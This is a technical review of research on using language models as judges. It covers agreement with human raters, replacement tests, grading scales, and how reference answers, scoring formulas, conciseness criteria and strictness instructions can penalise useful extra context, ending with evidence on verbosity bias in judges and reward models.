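*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 LLMs with people on the 20 datasets in its JUDGE-BENCH collection. GPT-4o's average kappa was 0.28 on datasets with categories, and its average rank correlation was 0.50 on datasets with graded scores, but the results varied widely between datasets. On QAGS, its kappa was 0.72, against 0.74 for a single human rater compared with the combined human label. On the categories in Topical Chat, a set of conversations, its kappa was 0.05, against 0.58 for the human rater. On graded scores of recipes, its rank correlation was 0.78, higher than the human rater's 0.65.

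Every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts on the graded datasets. Bavaresco and colleagues tentatively suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features. They recommend checking a judge against people on each task before using it for that task. The models they tested are now old, but newer results also vary widely between tasks.

### The alternative annotator test

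A comparison of two coefficients does not tell a developer whether the judge is good enough to replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror designed a procedure for making that decision in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). At least three people and the judge score the same answers, usually 50 to 100 of them. The test then works as follows:

1. Leave out one person.
2. For each answer, measure how closely the judge matches the remaining people, and how closely the left-out person matches them. For categories, this is the share of the remaining people who chose the same label. For numerical scores, it is the typical distance from their scores.
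3. Calculate the share of answers on which the judge matches the others at least as well as the left-out person does. Then calculate the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the judge. A tie counts towards both.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly greater than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, because human labels cost more than the judge's.
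5. Repeat this for each person, with a statistical correction for running several tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

The allowance lets a judge pass while doing slightly worse than the people it would replace. Passing is evidence that the judge is an acceptable substitute for one more rater, but does not show that it is as accurate as an expert.

Calderon and colleagues tested six LLMs on ten datasets. With a plain prompt, at least five of the six passed on each of three datasets, two based on restaurant reviews and one on climate articles. None passed on comparisons of chatbot conversations or on ratings of summaries. With four worked examples added to the prompt, two passed on the summaries. Results also differed between criteria within a dataset. Most LLMs passed for the coherence and relevance of summaries but failed for consistency and fluency,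 so a developer should test each criterion separately.

A judge can also pass the test while penalising every answer that has useful extra context. Suppose three experts give identical scores to 100 answers, and 10 of the answers have such context. The judge matches the experts on the other 90 and scores these 10 one point too low. Its share in step 3 is 0.90 and each expert's is 1.00. The gap of 0.10 is well within the allowance of 0.2, and with 100 answers the result is statistically significant, so the judge beats all three experts under the test's rules. Running the test separately for each response type would expose the problem, provided each type has enough answers.

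*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a newer version that doesn't need the same people to label every answer, which is often impractical with crowd workers. It repeatedly draws a small panel of human labels for each answer, replaces one label with the judge's and checks how much the panel's agreement changes. The judge passes if we can be statistically confident that disagreement rises by no more than 10%, the default limit. If human agreement is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so the panel that includes the judge must have agreement of at least 0.56.

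Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs as judges on 20 datasets. They passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35.3%) with the standard prompt, and in 95 (47.3%) with the best prompt for each combination. About 100 answers were often enough for the test. The researchers recommend it only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that people agree too little with each other for a judge to match them.

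In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues had more success with the original test. Using 631 German students' answers in economics and medicine, they found an LLM and prompt that passed for 90 of 103 grading criteria. They had 523 prompt configurations and 15 LLMs to choose from, so the best result may be partly due to luck. A developer who searches this widely should confirm the winner on held-out answers.

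### How many grades to use

Judges and people usually agree more often when there are fewer grades, partly because fewer grades leave fewer ways to disagree. In *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), nine experts and three LLM judges graded 303 long reports written by AI research tools, marking each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. The macro F1 between judges and experts was between 0.53 and 0.57. When the researchers counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", it rose to between 0.72 and 0.76.

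Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to distinguish better reports from worse ones, but the rise in agreement alone does not establish that. Merging two grades removes every disagreement between them, and random guessing scores higher with two grades than with three (about 0.50 against 0.33 if all grades are equally common). Judges probably do find partial credit harder to apply, but merging grades also discards information. A developer looking for a one-point penalty may need the finer scale, as the thirty hidden penalties in the worked example show.

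Sharma and colleagues also note that their two-grade result exceeds HealthBench's 0.709, but the comparison means little because the two benchmarks use different answers, criteria and human raters. Their tests of rubric wording are more informative because each test changes only one thing. Adding short examples to the criteria raised two-grade agreement by about 1 to 3 points, while having an LLM expand and rephrase them lowered it by about 20 points.

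Exact agreement can also be lower on longer scales. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini-3-Flash grade 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. It matched the reference label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, a yes-or-no question. On four criteria with ordered levels, such as helpfulness and naturalness, it matched exactly only 38–58% of the time but was within one level 85–93% of the time. Its scores clustered towards the ends of the scale.

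The average and the ranking can both look right despite this kind of clustering. If people give half the answers a 2 and half a 4, and the judge gives them a 1 and a 5, the correlation is 1 and the average signed error is 0, but every score is off by a point. A table of how often people and the judge use each grade would show the problem.

The same test also covered response length, with answers labelled too short, about right or too long. Gemini-3-Flash chose the reference label 81% of the time overall but recognised only 14% of the answers labelled too long, which shows why a developer should check each label separately, especially an uncommon one. The reference labels were also synthetic, so this is weaker evidence about human opinion than the other comparisons here. A second round of annotation on 50 conversations did agree with the labels reasonably well (a kappa of 0.69).

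### Consistency and agreement

Developers sometimes run a judge several times on the same answers and treat stable scores as a sign of reliability. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, tested this assumption with two small judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each judge scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same answers.

LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%, but their correlations with the average human score were only 0.275 and 0.340. On average, LLaMA's scores were 23 points too high and Qwen's nearly 10. Disagreement between people cannot explain this, because the human raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.967 on average.

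So the more consistent judge was further from the human scores. The two judges also correlated better with each other (0.531) than either did with people, so treating their agreement as confirmation would have been misleading too. Larger judges may agree with people much better, and all 300 answers came from a version of GPT-2, which is very weak by current standards. But a judge of any size that always takes a point off for useful extra context will score perfectly on a consistency test.

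## How a rubric turns useful context into a lower score

A negative signed error on answers with useful extra context shows that the judge scores them too low, but not why. The cause is often the rubric or the material supplied with it. A correct and helpful answer can lose marks because the reference answer is short, a formula counts every unmatched statement as an error, or a conciseness criterion does not define "unnecessary". It can also lose marks because the developer told the judge to be strict or because the judge cannot check the extra claims. Several of these causes can affect the same answer, and the judge's stated reason may not distinguish between them. For example, the judge gave the chicken answer a 3 for "unrequested information", which would fit most of these causes.

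### A short reference answer becomes a limit

Developers give the judge a reference answer to show what a correct answer must contain, but the judge may treat it as everything a correct answer is allowed to contain. Suppose the reference for the chicken question is "74 °C (165 °F)" and the rubric gives full marks to an answer that "matches the reference". The model's answer has the right temperature, but it also includes advice about the probe, which isn't in the reference. The answer gets a 5 if the judge takes "matches" to mean "agrees with", but loses marks if the judge takes it to mean "has the same content as".

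Experts and models also tend to write differently. Qodo, which makes AI coding tools, describes this problem in *Evaluating RAG for large scale codebases*. Its experts' handwritten reference answers differed in style from its system's answers, which made it harder to decide whether the system was correct. Qodo then had the system draft reference answers from source material the experts had picked, and the experts edited or discarded the drafts.

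The most direct evidence for this cause comes from *Beyond Case Law*, the benchmark in which nearly all the judge's errors were false rejections. Its questions come from a Korean government petition portal, and its reference answers are the National Fire Agency's official replies. The judge, GPT-4o, received the question, the official reply and the model's answer, and had to return 1 if the answer was "factually correct and sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer" and 0 otherwise.

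That prompt does not forbid extra detail, but according to the paper's analysis of the disagreements, false rejections occurred mostly when the official reply was brief and the model's answer was more specific.

In the paper's example, someone asked whether detectors could be left out anywhere on a vehicle ramp open to the outside air. The official reply was that the ramp might qualify for an exemption covering places such as barns, where moving air stops detectors from working properly, and that the person should settle the details with the local fire station. GPT-4o's answer listed eight kinds of exempt location from the technical standard, including the kind in the official reply. People accepted the answer, but the judge rejected it.

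This could be a penalty on extra detail, but there are two other explanations. GPT-4o left out the advice to consult the fire station, and the paper suggests that the judge probably penalised the answer for giving a list instead of that advice. Most of the list also has little to do with a vehicle ramp, and a strict reader could call items such as bathrooms and places with corrosive gas padding. The judge returned only a single digit, so its reason for the score is unknown.

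The paper's explanations also conflict. One appendix illustrates the judge's strictness with answers that give too little detail, while another attributes the false rejections mainly to answers that give more than the reference. Both may be true of different answers, but the paper does not count each kind, compare the rejection rates for brief and long official replies, or state how many answers people rated. Its commentary on a false acceptance is also confused, because it criticises the judge for fixating on a missing mention of the Ministry of National Defense even though the judge accepted that answer. A short reference is a plausible cause of some of the false rejections, but the paper does not show how many.

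#### Reference answers still help overall

Removing the reference would be a mistake. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had five LLMs mark individual answers to finance, mathematics and reasoning questions as correct or incorrect. On questions a judge had answered wrongly itself, its kappa with human experts was 0.03–0.18 without a reference answer and 0.56–0.81 with one written by a person. On questions the judge could answer, the reference raised agreement by less, from 0.23–0.61 to 0.43–0.73. Current models can answer many more questions unaided than these older ones, but they will still get some wrong.

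The reference has to be right. When the researchers put mistakes in the references, the judges rejected many more correct answers. The researchers also checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for an earlier benchmark and found that 15 were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

Some judges noticed that an edited reference was wrong and overruled it, so judges don't always defer to the reference. However, the study did not test brief references. Its human-written references included full reasoning as well as the final answer, and the experts graded correctness rather than helpfulness. The results are a good reason to give the judge a correct reference, but they don't show how the judge will treat a true statement missing from the reference.

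### A formula counts every extra statement as an error

Sometimes the penalty comes from how the score is calculated. Ragas, an open-source toolkit for evaluating systems that look up documents before they answer, has a metric called answer correctness. According to Ragas' *nvidia metrics*, this metric calls an LLM three times. Two calls break the answer and the reference into standalone statements, and the third classifies them.

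Ragas' *Answer Correctness* defines the classes. A statement in both the answer and the reference is a true positive. A statement in the reference but not in the answer is a false negative. A statement in the answer but not in the reference is a false positive, whether or not it is true. The factual part of the score is the F1 formula applied to these counts:

factual score = matched / (matched + 0.5 × (extra + missing))

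Suppose the reference is the single statement that chicken should reach 74 °C. A model gives that temperature and adds three true statements: put the probe in the thickest part, keep it off the bone, and check more than one place. One statement matches, three are extra and none is missing, so the factual score is

1 / (1 + 0.5 × 3) = 0.4

The temperature alone would score 1.

The documentation's example of a bad answer scores above 0.4. The reference is "Einstein was born in 1879 in Germany", and the answer is that Einstein was born in Spain in 1879. The year matches, Spain is extra and Germany is missing, which gives 1 / (1 + 0.5 × 2) = 0.5. An answer with the wrong country therefore gets a higher factual score than a completely true answer with three pieces of useful advice, because the formula counts both the mistake and the advice as statements that the reference lacks.

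The penalty is largest when the reference is short. If the reference had five statements and the answer matched them all, three extra ones would reduce the score only to 5 / 6.5, or 0.77. A developer might therefore add the three pieces of advice to the chicken reference. The full answer would then score 1, but an answer with only the temperature would have three missing statements and score 0.4. This moves the penalty from the detailed answer to the short one, so a rubric needs to treat essential and optional content differently.

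Ragas's final score is a weighted average of the factual score and a measure of how similar the answer and the reference are in meaning. The developer can change the weights. With equal weights and a similarity of 0.9, the chicken answer's final score is 0.65. Ragas can also convert the score to a pass or a fail, and this answer would fail at a threshold of 0.7.

No experiment is needed to establish this cause, because the penalty follows from the score's definition if the LLM classifies the statements correctly. Evidence is needed only on whether people think the lower scores are wrong, and Qodo's team thought they were. They found that the score "suffered greatly" when the answer and the reference differed in detail, even though both were valid and useful. This happened often enough that they built their own judge, with prompts less sensitive to minor factual differences and examples scored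 by experts. Both judges' scores correlated reasonably well with experts' scores, but the new judge's correlated better, especially among high-scoring answers. This is one company's account and gives no figures, but it is consistent with the formula.

F1 works well for tasks where the reference is a complete list of what belongs in the answer. If a user asks who signed a contract, an extra name is usually a mistake, and a score that ignored it would reward a model for listing everyone mentioned in the document. Explanations and instructions rarely have such a list.

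### A conciseness criterion leaves "unnecessary" undefined

Many rubrics include a criterion for conciseness. Strands Agents' *Conciseness Evaluator* grades on a three-level scale whether a response communicates efficiently "without unnecessary verbosity". In Google Cloud's *Metric prompt templates for model-based evaluation*, a good summary covers the relevant details without being "too verbose or terse". Neither phrase gives the judge a way to decide what is necessary.

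Two judges can follow the same rubric and disagree about whether the probe advice is necessary. The user asked only for a temperature, so a judge that considers just the literal question will find the advice unnecessary, while one that considers the user's goal of cooking chicken safely will find it useful.

Arize's *Conciseness*, a ready-made criterion from a company that sells evaluation software, is more specific, but it lists potentially useful context alongside padding. The judge checks whether a response uses the fewest words needed to answer the question fully, looking for pleasantries, hedging, comments by the model about itself, repetition and "unsolicited explanations". The first four are usually padding, but an unsolicited explanation may be the most useful part of the answer. The judge labels each response "verbose", which scores 0, or "concise", which scores 1, with no score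 in between.

Arize warns that the criterion does not measure correctness or helpfulness, and recommends adapting the prompt to each use. Useful context can lower an answer's score when a developer combines the conciseness result with others and calls the combined score "quality". If the judge gives the chicken answer 1 for correctness and 0 for conciseness, and the developer weights the two equally, the answer scores 0.5, while an answer that gives only the temperature scores 1.

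#### When brevity is the quality wanted

Developers sometimes have good reason to measure brevity. People may be listening to the answer or reading it on a small screen, and companies often pay for each word a model generates. *ConCISE* (Ghafari, Kol and colleagues, 2025) offers a measure for these cases. It defines an answer as concise if removing any words would harm its meaning or accuracy.

To estimate this, an LLM produces three shorter versions of the answer: a summary in new words, a selection of the most relevant sentences, and a copy with the non-essential words taken out. If the original has A words and the three versions have S, E and W words, the score is

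ConCISE = (S/A + E/A + W/A) / 3

If the LLM can cut a 100-word answer to 40, 50 and 60 words, the answer scores 0.5. An answer that the LLM cannot shorten scores 1. (The paper describes S, E and W as differences in length, but with that reading a wordier answer would get a higher score.)

For the test, GPT-4o rewrote answers to questions based on 50 Wikipedia pages, adding repetition and filler but no new facts. Three people then rated how concise the answers were. The best version of the measure had a rank correlation of 0.63 with their ratings. For an LLM simply asked to rate conciseness from 0 to 10, the correlation was −0.11, which is not significantly different from zero.

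The prompt for that simple rating illustrates the problem with undefined criteria. It described a concise answer as one that avoids "unnecessary elaboration or redundancy", but it did not include the question, so the LLM had little basis for deciding what was necessary. Adding the question may not be enough. In another test, the LLM had the question and picked the more concise of two answers, but it agreed with people only 39% of the time, compared with 90–94% for ConCISE.

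These results show that ConCISE can detect padding, but not how it treats useful extra context, because the researchers made the long answers without adding facts. The chicken answer has 15 words if each number and unit counts as one. If the LLM treated the probe advice as outside the "core meaning" and cut all three versions to the temperature, the answer would score 4/15, or 0.27. If it kept the advice, the score would be close to 1. Ghafari and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that financial disclosures and explanations in teaching may look redundant even though they matter.

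A conciseness measure is legitimate when the developer wants short answers and reports the result as conciseness. People who grade answers for overall helpfulness apply a different standard, so a judge that measures brevity will disagree with them even when it works perfectly.

### An instruction to be strict

Developers often tell a judge to be critical because it gives almost everything high marks, which makes good and mediocre answers hard to tell apart. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton tried to fix this by adding three lines to a judge's prompt. The first was "Act as an extremely harsh, but fair evaluator." The second reminded the judge to respond as a harsh critic, and the third told it to review its response and revise it if it wasn't harsh enough.

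The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 400 explanations from each of four models on nine criteria, with and without the extra lines. The average fell for every model on eight of the criteria, usually by between 0.05 and 0.5 points on a five-point scale. The coherence score for GPT-OSS-120B's own explanations fell the most, from 4.86 to 3.63, while the other three models' coherence scores fell by only 0.39 to 0.53. The original prompt already included an instruction to give "very critical" evaluations, so the test measured the effect of making a critical judge harsher.

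The scores also became more spread out, which Overton regards as an improvement. But no person graded the explanations, so it is unclear whether the lower scores are more accurate. The test also doesn't show a penalty on extra context. The score for relevance, the criterion most closely related to extra context, stayed at 5.00 for three models and fell to 4.99 for the fourth.

Strictness will still probably hurt detailed answers more than terse ones, because every additional claim gives the judge another chance to find fault. Suppose a judge wrongly objects to 3% of true claims and fails any answer that contains a claim it objects to. It will fail 3% of correct answers with one claim and, if its mistakes are independent, 26% of correct answers with ten. If an instruction to be harsh doubles the rate of mistaken objections to 6%, the failure rates rise to 6% and 46%. That is an increase of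 3 percentage points for the short answers and 20 for the long ones, even though the instruction does not mention length.

A rubric can avoid part of this problem by defining strictness. Krumdick and colleagues told their expert graders to reject an answer if any part of it was wrong. That rule suits finance questions, where one wrong figure can make an answer useless, and it specifies which fault to penalize. If a judge is told only to "be harsh" and finds no factual mistake, it may take marks off for something else, such as advice that the user did not request.

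### The judge cannot check the extra claim

A reference answer of "74 °C" confirms the temperature but provides no evidence about probes. The judge has to assess the probe advice from its own knowledge or treat it as unsupported. Some rubrics rule out the first option. Google Cloud's template for grading summaries requires the response to contain only information from the source text. This is sensible for a summary, since readers expect it to describe the source. But if a developer copied the rule into a rubric for answering questions, the judge would have to penalise the probe advice unless the source included it, even if the judge would otherwise have marked it correct.

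In *RUMBA*, a benchmark of how models remember their users, the judges saw a question about a user, a reference answer and the model's answer, but not the long conversations that the answer came from. If a model gave the right answer and added a detail about the user, the judge could not check whether the detail was true. The rubric therefore had four labels: 0 for a wrong or missing answer, 1 for an incomplete one, 2 for one equivalent to the reference, and 3 for one that is right on the main point but adds information that neither the question nor the reference supports. Labels 2 and 3 both count as correct.

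The 16 correct answers that DeepSeek-R1 labelled over-informative therefore lost no marks in the final score, so they were not false rejections. The harmful errors occurred when a judge labelled an over-informative answer wrong or incomplete. DeepSeek-R1 made that error once in its 96 disagreements with people. POLLUX, a judge trained for Russian, made it 16 times in 77 disagreements, labelling 3 answers wrong and 13 incomplete. Those 16 errors were among the 37 cases in which POLLUX rejected an answer that people accepted, and they affected about 1% of the benchmark's 1,543 questions.

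The paper concludes that POLLUX tends to penalise answers for incompleteness or unsupported extra details. The counts are consistent with that, but they don't show that the extra details caused the rejections. The linguist who classified the errors looked only at disagreements, and the paper doesn't report how many over-informative answers POLLUX graded correctly. If 43% of all acceptable answers were over-informative, we would expect about 16 of the 37 wrongly rejected answers to be over-informative even if the extra details had no effect. POLLUX also labelled 19 correct answers without extra details as incomplete, so it could make the same mistake without them.

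The rubric's wording does not explain the difference between the judges either. Only DeepSeek-R1 was instructed not to use external knowledge, yet POLLUX rejected far more over-informative answers. The two judges also graded different sets of answers, one in English and one in Russian. Both most often failed to work out whether the answer had the same main point as the reference, which accounted for 50 of POLLUX's errors and 87 of DeepSeek-R1's. In another 21 cases, POLLUX's reasoning was mostly plausible but its verdict did not follow from it. Extra detail might make the main point harder to identify, but a clearer rule about extra content would not correct a verdict that contradicts the judge's reasoning.

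#### Some suspicion is justified

Extra context is useful only if it is true. In RUMBA, an unsupported detail might be something the model invented about the user's job or family, and a judge that ignored it would reward a fabrication. The benchmark also instructed models to keep answers short and leave out unnecessary explanations, so an added detail was a minor failure to follow instructions even if it was true.

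Accepting claims that the judge cannot check also lets wrong answers through. Label 3 was meant to protect good answers with extra details, but POLLUX gave it to 19 wrong answers and DeepSeek-R1 gave it to 11. All 30 counted as correct.

Lack of knowledge can also make a judge more lenient. *Development and Application of an LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation Method* (Dünschede, 2025) compared GPT-4o mini's scores with those of employees at a German company whose chatbot answers questions about its training seminars. The employees and GPT-4o mini gave different relevance scores in 15 cases, and GPT-4o mini's score was higher in 13 of them. The employees knew the full range of seminars and marked down answers that left some out, while the judge had only the information in its prompt.

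Giving the judge a source to check against does not always fix the problem. In one case, the chatbot correctly gave the online price of a basic database course as €1,791, but the judge ruled the answer unsupported even though the price was in the documents it received. When Dünschede removed an advanced course with a similar name from the documents, the judge accepted the answer. Changing only the advanced course's price did not help. A judge may therefore mark a claim as unsupported because it failed to find the support, and a longer source gives it more chances to make that mistake.

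### Testing which cause is responsible

Developers can guess a cause from a list of the judge's errors, but to confirm it they have to change something and see whether the score changes. Dünschede did this on a small scale. The company's grading guidelines allowed extra content as long as it did not contradict the reference answer, but in three of five disagreements about correctness, GPT-4o mini gave a 3 on a four-point scale where people gave a 4. In the other two, it gave a higher score than people did.

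One of the three concerned a customer who asked about discounts. The chatbot's answer covered everything in the reference and added that the company would make sure the customer got the most favourable discount available. The judge's score rose from 3 to 4 when Dünschede deleted that addition, but also when Dünschede kept it and reworded the rest of the answer to resemble the reference. The first result is therefore not clear evidence of a penalty on extra content. The judge may have been responding to the total difference between the two texts, to which both the addition and the wording contributed. The answer may also have been so close to the boundary between 3 and 4 that almost any small edit would have changed its score, although each score was the majority result of three runs.

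A developer can extend this test by keeping the answer the same and changing what else the judge receives. The test should use answers that include useful extra context and that people scored highly but the judge did not.

| Change | What a higher score suggests |
|---|---|
| Add a source that confirms the extra claims, without changing the reference | The judge could not check the claims |
| State that the reference is a minimum and that answers may go beyond it | The judge treated the reference as a limit |
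| Remove the conciseness criterion from the prompt and the total | The judge counted the context as unnecessary |
| Remove the instruction to be strict | The judge was looking for faults |

For a formula such as Ragas', the developer can simply recalculate the score without the extra statements.

Each change should also be tested on terse and padded answers. Removing an instruction to be strict will probably raise every score, so the instruction explains the penalty on useful context only if answers with that context gain more than terse ones. If padded answers gain as much as those with useful context, the change has made the judge more tolerant of length in general. Experiments that vary length while holding content fixed can measure that tolerance directly.

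## Whether judges reward or punish longer answers

Early research on LLM judges found that they prefer longer answers even when the extra length adds nothing, a tendency called verbosity bias. This would lead a developer to expect judges to reward useful extra context, not penalize it. Newer experiments have found preferences for both longer and shorter answers. The preference depends largely on what makes an answer longer, and few experiments have added content that people value.

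### Verbosity bias and length-controlled win rates

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) summarises the early findings. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described LLM judges that favoured longer answers from chat assistants, and Saito and colleagues found that LLM judges favoured longer answers more than people did. This comparison matters because people also choose the longer of two answers slightly more than half the time.

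Verbosity bias was a practical problem for AlpacaEval, a benchmark that reports a model's win rate, meaning how often a judge prefers its answers to those of a baseline model. A developer could raise the win rate by making a model wordier. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled win rate to prevent this. As *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) explains, the method fits a regression to the judge's preferences and then removes the part due to length. In simplified form, the regression is

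log-odds that the model wins = quality term + length term

Suppose two models are equally good, so the quality term is 0, but one writes longer answers and its length term is 0.8. The judge will prefer the longer answers about 69% of the time. Setting the length term to 0 brings the predicted win rate to 50%. Win rates adjusted this way were harder to manipulate with wordy answers, and they matched the rankings from human votes on Chatbot Arena more closely.

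However, the regression doesn't account for why one answer is longer. If a model's answers are longer because they include useful context, and the judge rightly prefers them, the regression can attribute part of that preference to length, and the adjustment then removes it. This may happen often. Hu and colleagues argue that judges prefer longer answers mainly because they contain more information. So although a length-controlled win rate can discourage padding, it can't show whether a judge treats extra context as people do.

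### Natural pairs of long and short answers

Recent LLM judges still tend to choose the longer answer when nobody controls the length. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared summaries of 200 articles, and the longer summary won about 74% of the pairs that had a winner. The winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. But a longer summary may cover more of the article, so the 74% alone is not evidence of bias.

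*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) collects 1.3 million human preferences between answers to questions that need a detailed explanation. On a sample of the data, GPT-4o disagreed with people on 419 pairs, choosing the longer answer in 248 and the shorter in 171. Gemini 2.5 Flash split 248 to 184, and Llama 4 Scout was closer to even at 232 to 199. Jahan and colleagues describe GPT-4o and Gemini as biased towards length, but they don't report how often people preferred the shorter answer. If people preferred it in 59% of the pairs, a judge whose mistakes were unrelated to length would also choose the longer answer in about 59% of its disagreements, as GPT-4o did.

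*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of judges that grade answers about images, gives a better measure, which is the judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is preferred minus its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is. The result is zero if length has no effect on the judge's mistakes. The study also found that judges often chose the more informative answer when the other was correct. When such pairs made up half of the test, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. They were rewarding extra information without checking it properly, which is a different fault from rewarding padding.

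People seem to distinguish between information and padding. Jahan and colleagues used nine features of the answers to predict which one people preferred. Completeness and conciseness had positive weights of 0.41 and 0.17, so people tended to prefer answers that covered more and answers that wasted fewer words. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a judge that always favors longer answers, or always favors shorter ones, will sometimes disagree with people.

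### Adding filler and cutting answers short

To separate length from quality, researchers edit the answers. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used this method to test five judge models, all now several generations old. For each of 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer and then an expanded version that was meant to add elaboration but no new facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. Each judge compared the two and could declare a tie, the verdict Soumik expected from an unbiased judge.

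The result for each judge is a single score:

length score = share of pairs where the judge prefers the longer answer − share where it prefers the shorter

Ties count towards neither share. A judge that always chooses the longer answer scores +1, one that always chooses the shorter scores −1, and one with no overall preference scores 0. Llama's +0.44 means it chose the longer answer 22 more times than the shorter across the 50 pairs, which would be 36 to 14 if there were no ties. Claude's −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer. The score measures how often a judge prefers longer answers, not how many points it would add or deduct for length when grading one answer on its own.

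A second test paired 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, with copies cut to about 40% of their length. Here the longer answer was more complete, so a good judge should choose it.

| Judge | Length score, plain prompt | Length score, step-by-step reasoning | Length score, reasoning and rubric | Preferred complete answer to cut one, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
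| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

The last column shows little about Llama or the Gemini models, because a judge that liked length would also choose the complete answer. It shows more about Claude. With the plain prompt, Claude did not favour the expanded answers but chose the complete answer every time, so it probably wasn't just choosing the shorter text. However, cutting 60% of an answer is likely to remove essential content, and that loss is much easier to recognise than the value of an optional tip.

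The small sample also makes Claude's apparent penalty on longer answers uncertain. If a judge declares no ties, the 95% margin of error on 50 pairs is about 0.28 either way, so −0.12 could easily be chance, and even +0.24 is borderline. Ties would narrow the margin. The materials are also flawed, because in 16 of the 50 pairs the attempted expansion came out shorter than the original. Soumik scored whichever answer was actually longer, but in those pairs that was not the one with added filler.

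The prompt also mattered. When Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's became slightly positive. Both rose a little further when the prompt combined reasoning with a rubric and Soumik ran each comparison in both orders. The rubric had criteria for completeness and depth of reasoning but none for conciseness, which may have favoured the longer answers. The rubric can't be the whole explanation, because most of GPT-4o's change came from asking for reasoning alone.

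Reasoning had a different effect in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had a model make the worse answer in each pair wordier, then tested whether a small judge, Qwen 3 4B, still rejected it. The judge scored 73.9 out of 100 without explicit reasoning and 83.5 with it. Reasoning probably helped because the worse answers had real faults to find, whereas Soumik's pairs were supposed to be equally good. Reasoning also improved Qwen's accuracy on pairs without padding, so better resistance to length doesn't explain the whole gain.

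The language of the answers can also affect how easily redundant text misleads a judge. In *BabelJudge* (2026), the same method of adding redundant text misled Qwen2.5-7B more often in Hindi (susceptibility score 0.250) than in English (0.075).

### Reward models that penalise verbosity

The clearest evidence that longer answers are penalised comes from reward models. A reward model is trained on preferences between answers to score each answer, and developers use the scores to train other models. Unlike a prompted judge, it does not follow a written rubric, so its behaviour can only suggest what an LLM judge might do.

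In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem, they collected a wrong answer and a correct answer of similar length, then had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite the correct one at greater length, which raised the average from 171 words to 477. They measured how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one.

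| Reward model | Correct answer concise | Correct answer verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model did no better than chance unless the correct answer was also much longer, which is ordinary verbosity bias. All four newer models did worse when the correct answer was verbose. Their developers had trained them on data curated to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

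This experiment comes closer than most to testing useful extra context. The rewriting prompt asked for more explanation, thorough detail on each step and additional context, so some of the added text might have helped a student. But there are no reported human ratings of the rewrites. The rewrites may have been tedious, and an 8-billion-parameter model could have introduced mistakes while nearly tripling the length, so some of them may have deserved their lower rewards.

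The same four models tended to give higher rewards to longer answers in RewardBench 2, a broad collection of prompts and answers, with rank correlations between length and reward of 0.27 to 0.47. The two results are compatible because longer answers from different models may also be better in other ways, and a reward model can prefer them for those reasons. Most of those other differences disappear when a researcher lengthens a single answer. A judge may therefore penalize added text even if its scores rise with length across a whole test set.

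### Why the findings can all be true

A good judge should treat filler and useful information differently, but most of the controlled experiments add only filler, so they provide little evidence about how judges score useful context. A judge could have a length score of zero on Soumik's pairs and still take two points off every answer with useful extra context.

An LLM judge can mistake useful detail for padding. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) includes a judge's account of its mistakes on a verbosity scale from 0 to 4, where 2 meant useful detail without padding and 4 meant extreme padding. The judge had given one answer a 4 for being "dramatically padded", but the correct label was 2, and its revised description was "a long but useful explanation". This is one example, and the judge wrote the account after seeing the correct labels, so it doesn't show how common the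 mistake is.

The grading format also affects which errors a developer can see. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judges rated single answers without a reference, and their scores clustered near the top of the scale. A judge that gives the short answer the top score can't rate a longer one higher, but it can rate it lower. The same judge might choose the longer answer in a pairwise comparison, where it has to pick a winner. Finding verbosity bias in pairwise comparisons therefore doesn't rule out a penalty on longer answers in single-answer grading.

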